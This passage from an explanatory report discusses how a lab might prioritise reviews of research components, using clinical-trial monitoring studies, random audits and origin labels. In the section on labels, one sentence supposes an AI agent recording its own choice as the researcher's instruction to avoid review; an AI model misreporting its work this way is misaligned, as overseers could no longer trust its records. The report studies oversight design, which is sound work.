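If faulty projects average four warnings and sound ones average one, and the two kinds are equally common, the threshold is about 2.2, so three warnings would justify a check. If sound projects are nine times as common, the threshold rises to about 3.7, and the lab would need four warnings. This calculation treats an unnecessary check and a missed fault as equally bad, so a lab for which missed faults are worse should act on fewer warnings.

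### What happened when monitors visited the unflagged sites

Clinical trials offer a direct test of whether warning signs lead checkers to the worst problems. A large trial may run at more than a hundred hospitals, too many for monitors to visit them all often. Many organisers therefore watch the incoming data for warning signs, such as late forms or departures from the protocol, and send monitors to the hospitals with the most.

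Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in a study called TEMPER, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*. They matched each of 42 sites that had set off warnings in three cancer trials with a site that monitors would not normally have visited at the time. The two sites in each pair had similar numbers of patients and had been running for a similar length of time. Monitors visited both, and a committee that didn't know which sites had set off warnings reviewed all the serious findings.

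| Sites with at least one new problem | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Major or critical | 88.1% | 81.0% |
| Major or critical, leaving out repeat consent | 85.7% | 59.5% |
| Critical | 36% | 19% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 23 percentage points. Many of the problems were failures to ask patients to consent again after the information about a trial changed. Because these changes were usually minor, the committee had recommended before the first analysis that Stenning and colleagues also compare the sites leaving out these problems. This comparison showed a clear difference of 26 percentage points. The difference in critical problems was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

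The warning signs had some value, but not enough for the organisers to ignore the other sites. Only three were even modestly linked to what monitors found: slow answers to queries about data, departures from the protocol, and the trial team's general concern about a site. Organisers also commonly treat late forms and high recruitment as warnings, but neither clearly predicted problems. The main measure may have understated the signs' value because it didn't distinguish a site with one major problem from a site with 20. A lab that tests its own warning signs should decide beforehand which faults matter and count every one.

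Other studies leave the question open. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* combined two studies and estimated that serious findings were 1.83 times as likely at visits prompted by warnings as at regular visits. The confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 6.55, so they could be about half as likely or more than six times as likely. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports that, at a hospital in Basel, studies rated as high-risk in advance had fewer findings than others. Perhaps their teams took more care, but a lab that relied on those ratings to find the most faults would have checked the wrong studies first.

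*Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result. The study examined 1,111 sites that software had flagged for unusual data. After the trial teams followed up, the data became more typical at 83% of them, compared with 56% of such sites in two older trials that hadn't used the software. Most of the authors work for the company that makes the software. They didn't inspect unflagged sites, so the study can't show whether the software had found the worst ones.

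There is better evidence that less checking can be enough. Brosteanu and colleagues randomly assigned clinical trial sites to extensive monitoring or to lighter monitoring that concentrated on each trial's main risks. Auditors who didn't know which kind each site had received found major problems in 64% of patients' records under extensive monitoring and 59% under lighter monitoring, which used less than half the resources. But neither approach seemed to prevent problems. The study therefore shows that the extra monitoring achieved little, but not that the lighter monitoring concentrated on the right risks.

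All of this concerns hospitals, where many of the faults were missing signatures or late reports. Nobody seems to have repeated TEMPER with AI research projects. A lab could do so with little effort by pairing each flagged project with an unflagged one and giving both to reviewers who don't know which one was flagged.

### Random audits

If a lab checks only what its rule ranks highly, it never learns whether the rule is wrong. Suppose the lab starts with a low *p* for human definitions and so never checks them. Its records will show no faults in those definitions, which will look like proof that the estimate was right.

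The remedy is to check a random sample of low-ranked components, including ones that people supplied. The two hours left over in the deception project could go towards this. They aren't enough to check either of the skipped components, but a lab with five such projects could pool ten hours to check components drawn from all of them. The lab should draw the components after the work is finished, so that nobody can prepare the chosen ones for inspection. The auditors should not see a component's rank or origin label until they have written down their findings.

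Clinical trials often use random checks and adjust the amount of checking based on the results. *Study protocol for a multicenter prospective randomized-controlled trial* describes a trial in which monitors verify the key data of one randomly chosen patient in every five. If a site has repeated problems, the sponsor can raise the share to half of patients. ICH's guideline likewise advises sponsors to adjust sample sizes based on earlier results.

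Labs can use the audits to update *p*, as long as they allow for the faults that auditors miss. If auditors find faults in 2 of 40 human definitions, and an audit catches half the faults, the best estimate from those audits is 2 / (40 × 0.5), or 10%. With so few faults, the lab should move its earlier estimate only part of the way toward 10%.

Showing that a fault rate is low takes many audits. The definition and the training code swap places in the checking order when *p* for human definitions is 0.06. To be 95% confident that *p* is below that, the lab would need about 100 audits in a row that found nothing, which would take 200 hours at two hours each. A large lab could do that many in a year and would learn other things from them, but a small team probably can't know its fault rates well enough for the label to change its plans.

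A random check of part of a large piece of work can also give too much confidence. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a document of *n* claims, of which *f* are false. If a reviewer checks *b* of them at random and never misjudges a claim, the chance that all the checked claims are true is

C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. With two false claims and five checks, a document of 10 claims passes 22% of the time and a document of 80 claims passes 88% of the time. Suppose half of all documents contain no false claims. A pass then means that the 10-claim document is sound with a probability of 82%, but the figure for the 80-claim document is 53%, hardly better than before the check. To reach 80% confidence, a reviewer would have to check 5 claims in the shorter document and 40 in the longer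 one.

If an overseer samples a few of an agent's many decisions and finds nothing wrong, that can show that the agent doesn't make mistakes constantly, but the sample will probably miss a single bad exclusion rule. Random audits are good for estimating fault rates across many projects, but they are a poor substitute for checking the decisions that a particular result depends on.

### Labels that reassure and labels that mislead

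Readers who assume that a component labelled "human" has been checked would overlook the definition in the deception project. A lab can make this mistake less likely by showing reviewers what checks each component has had before showing them where it came from. It can also require at least one check of any component with a high *L*, whoever supplied it. In the worked example, this rule would keep the definition on the list even if its *p* fell to 0.02.

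The label may also be wrong, because people misremember where ideas came from or don't admit that a chatbot supplied them. If a share *q* of "human" definitions really came from a model, the fault rate for the label is a mixture:

*p* = (1 − *q*) × *p*(human) + *q* × *p*(model).

With fault rates of 2% for people and 20% for models, a *q* of one quarter gives a combined rate of 6.5%, which puts the definition back ahead of the training code in the order of checking. A reviewer who used the 2% figure for everything labelled "human" would skip a component that the rule selects when the combined rate is used.

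Researchers may also write "human" on purpose, to avoid an extra review. An agent that has learned to avoid delays could similarly record its own choice as the researcher's instruction.

Penalties are an unattractive way to deter false labels. Suppose a false label lets a researcher skip a two-day review unless the lab catches it, and the lab checks one label in five against the logs and detects every false one it checks. Each false label then saves the researcher an average of 1.6 days, so the penalty for getting caught would have to take more than eight days of their time to outweigh the saving. A penalty that large would also fall on people who had honestly forgotten, and the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues suggests there would be many of them.

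A better approach is to reduce what people can gain from a false label. The lab can use session logs, where they exist, to determine a component's origin, and treat a "human" label without a log entry as "unknown" when it estimates *p*. It can pay for reviews from a central budget and assign them to other people, so that an honest label takes as little of the researcher's money and time as possible. It can also base the length of a review mainly on *L*, which is harder to disguise than origin because other people can see which conclusions rest on a component.

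Comparing a random sample of labels with the logs is still worthwhile because it lets the lab estimate *q*. If many "human" labels turn out to be wrong, the lab should stop giving components with that label a lower *p* until it has fixed how it records them.
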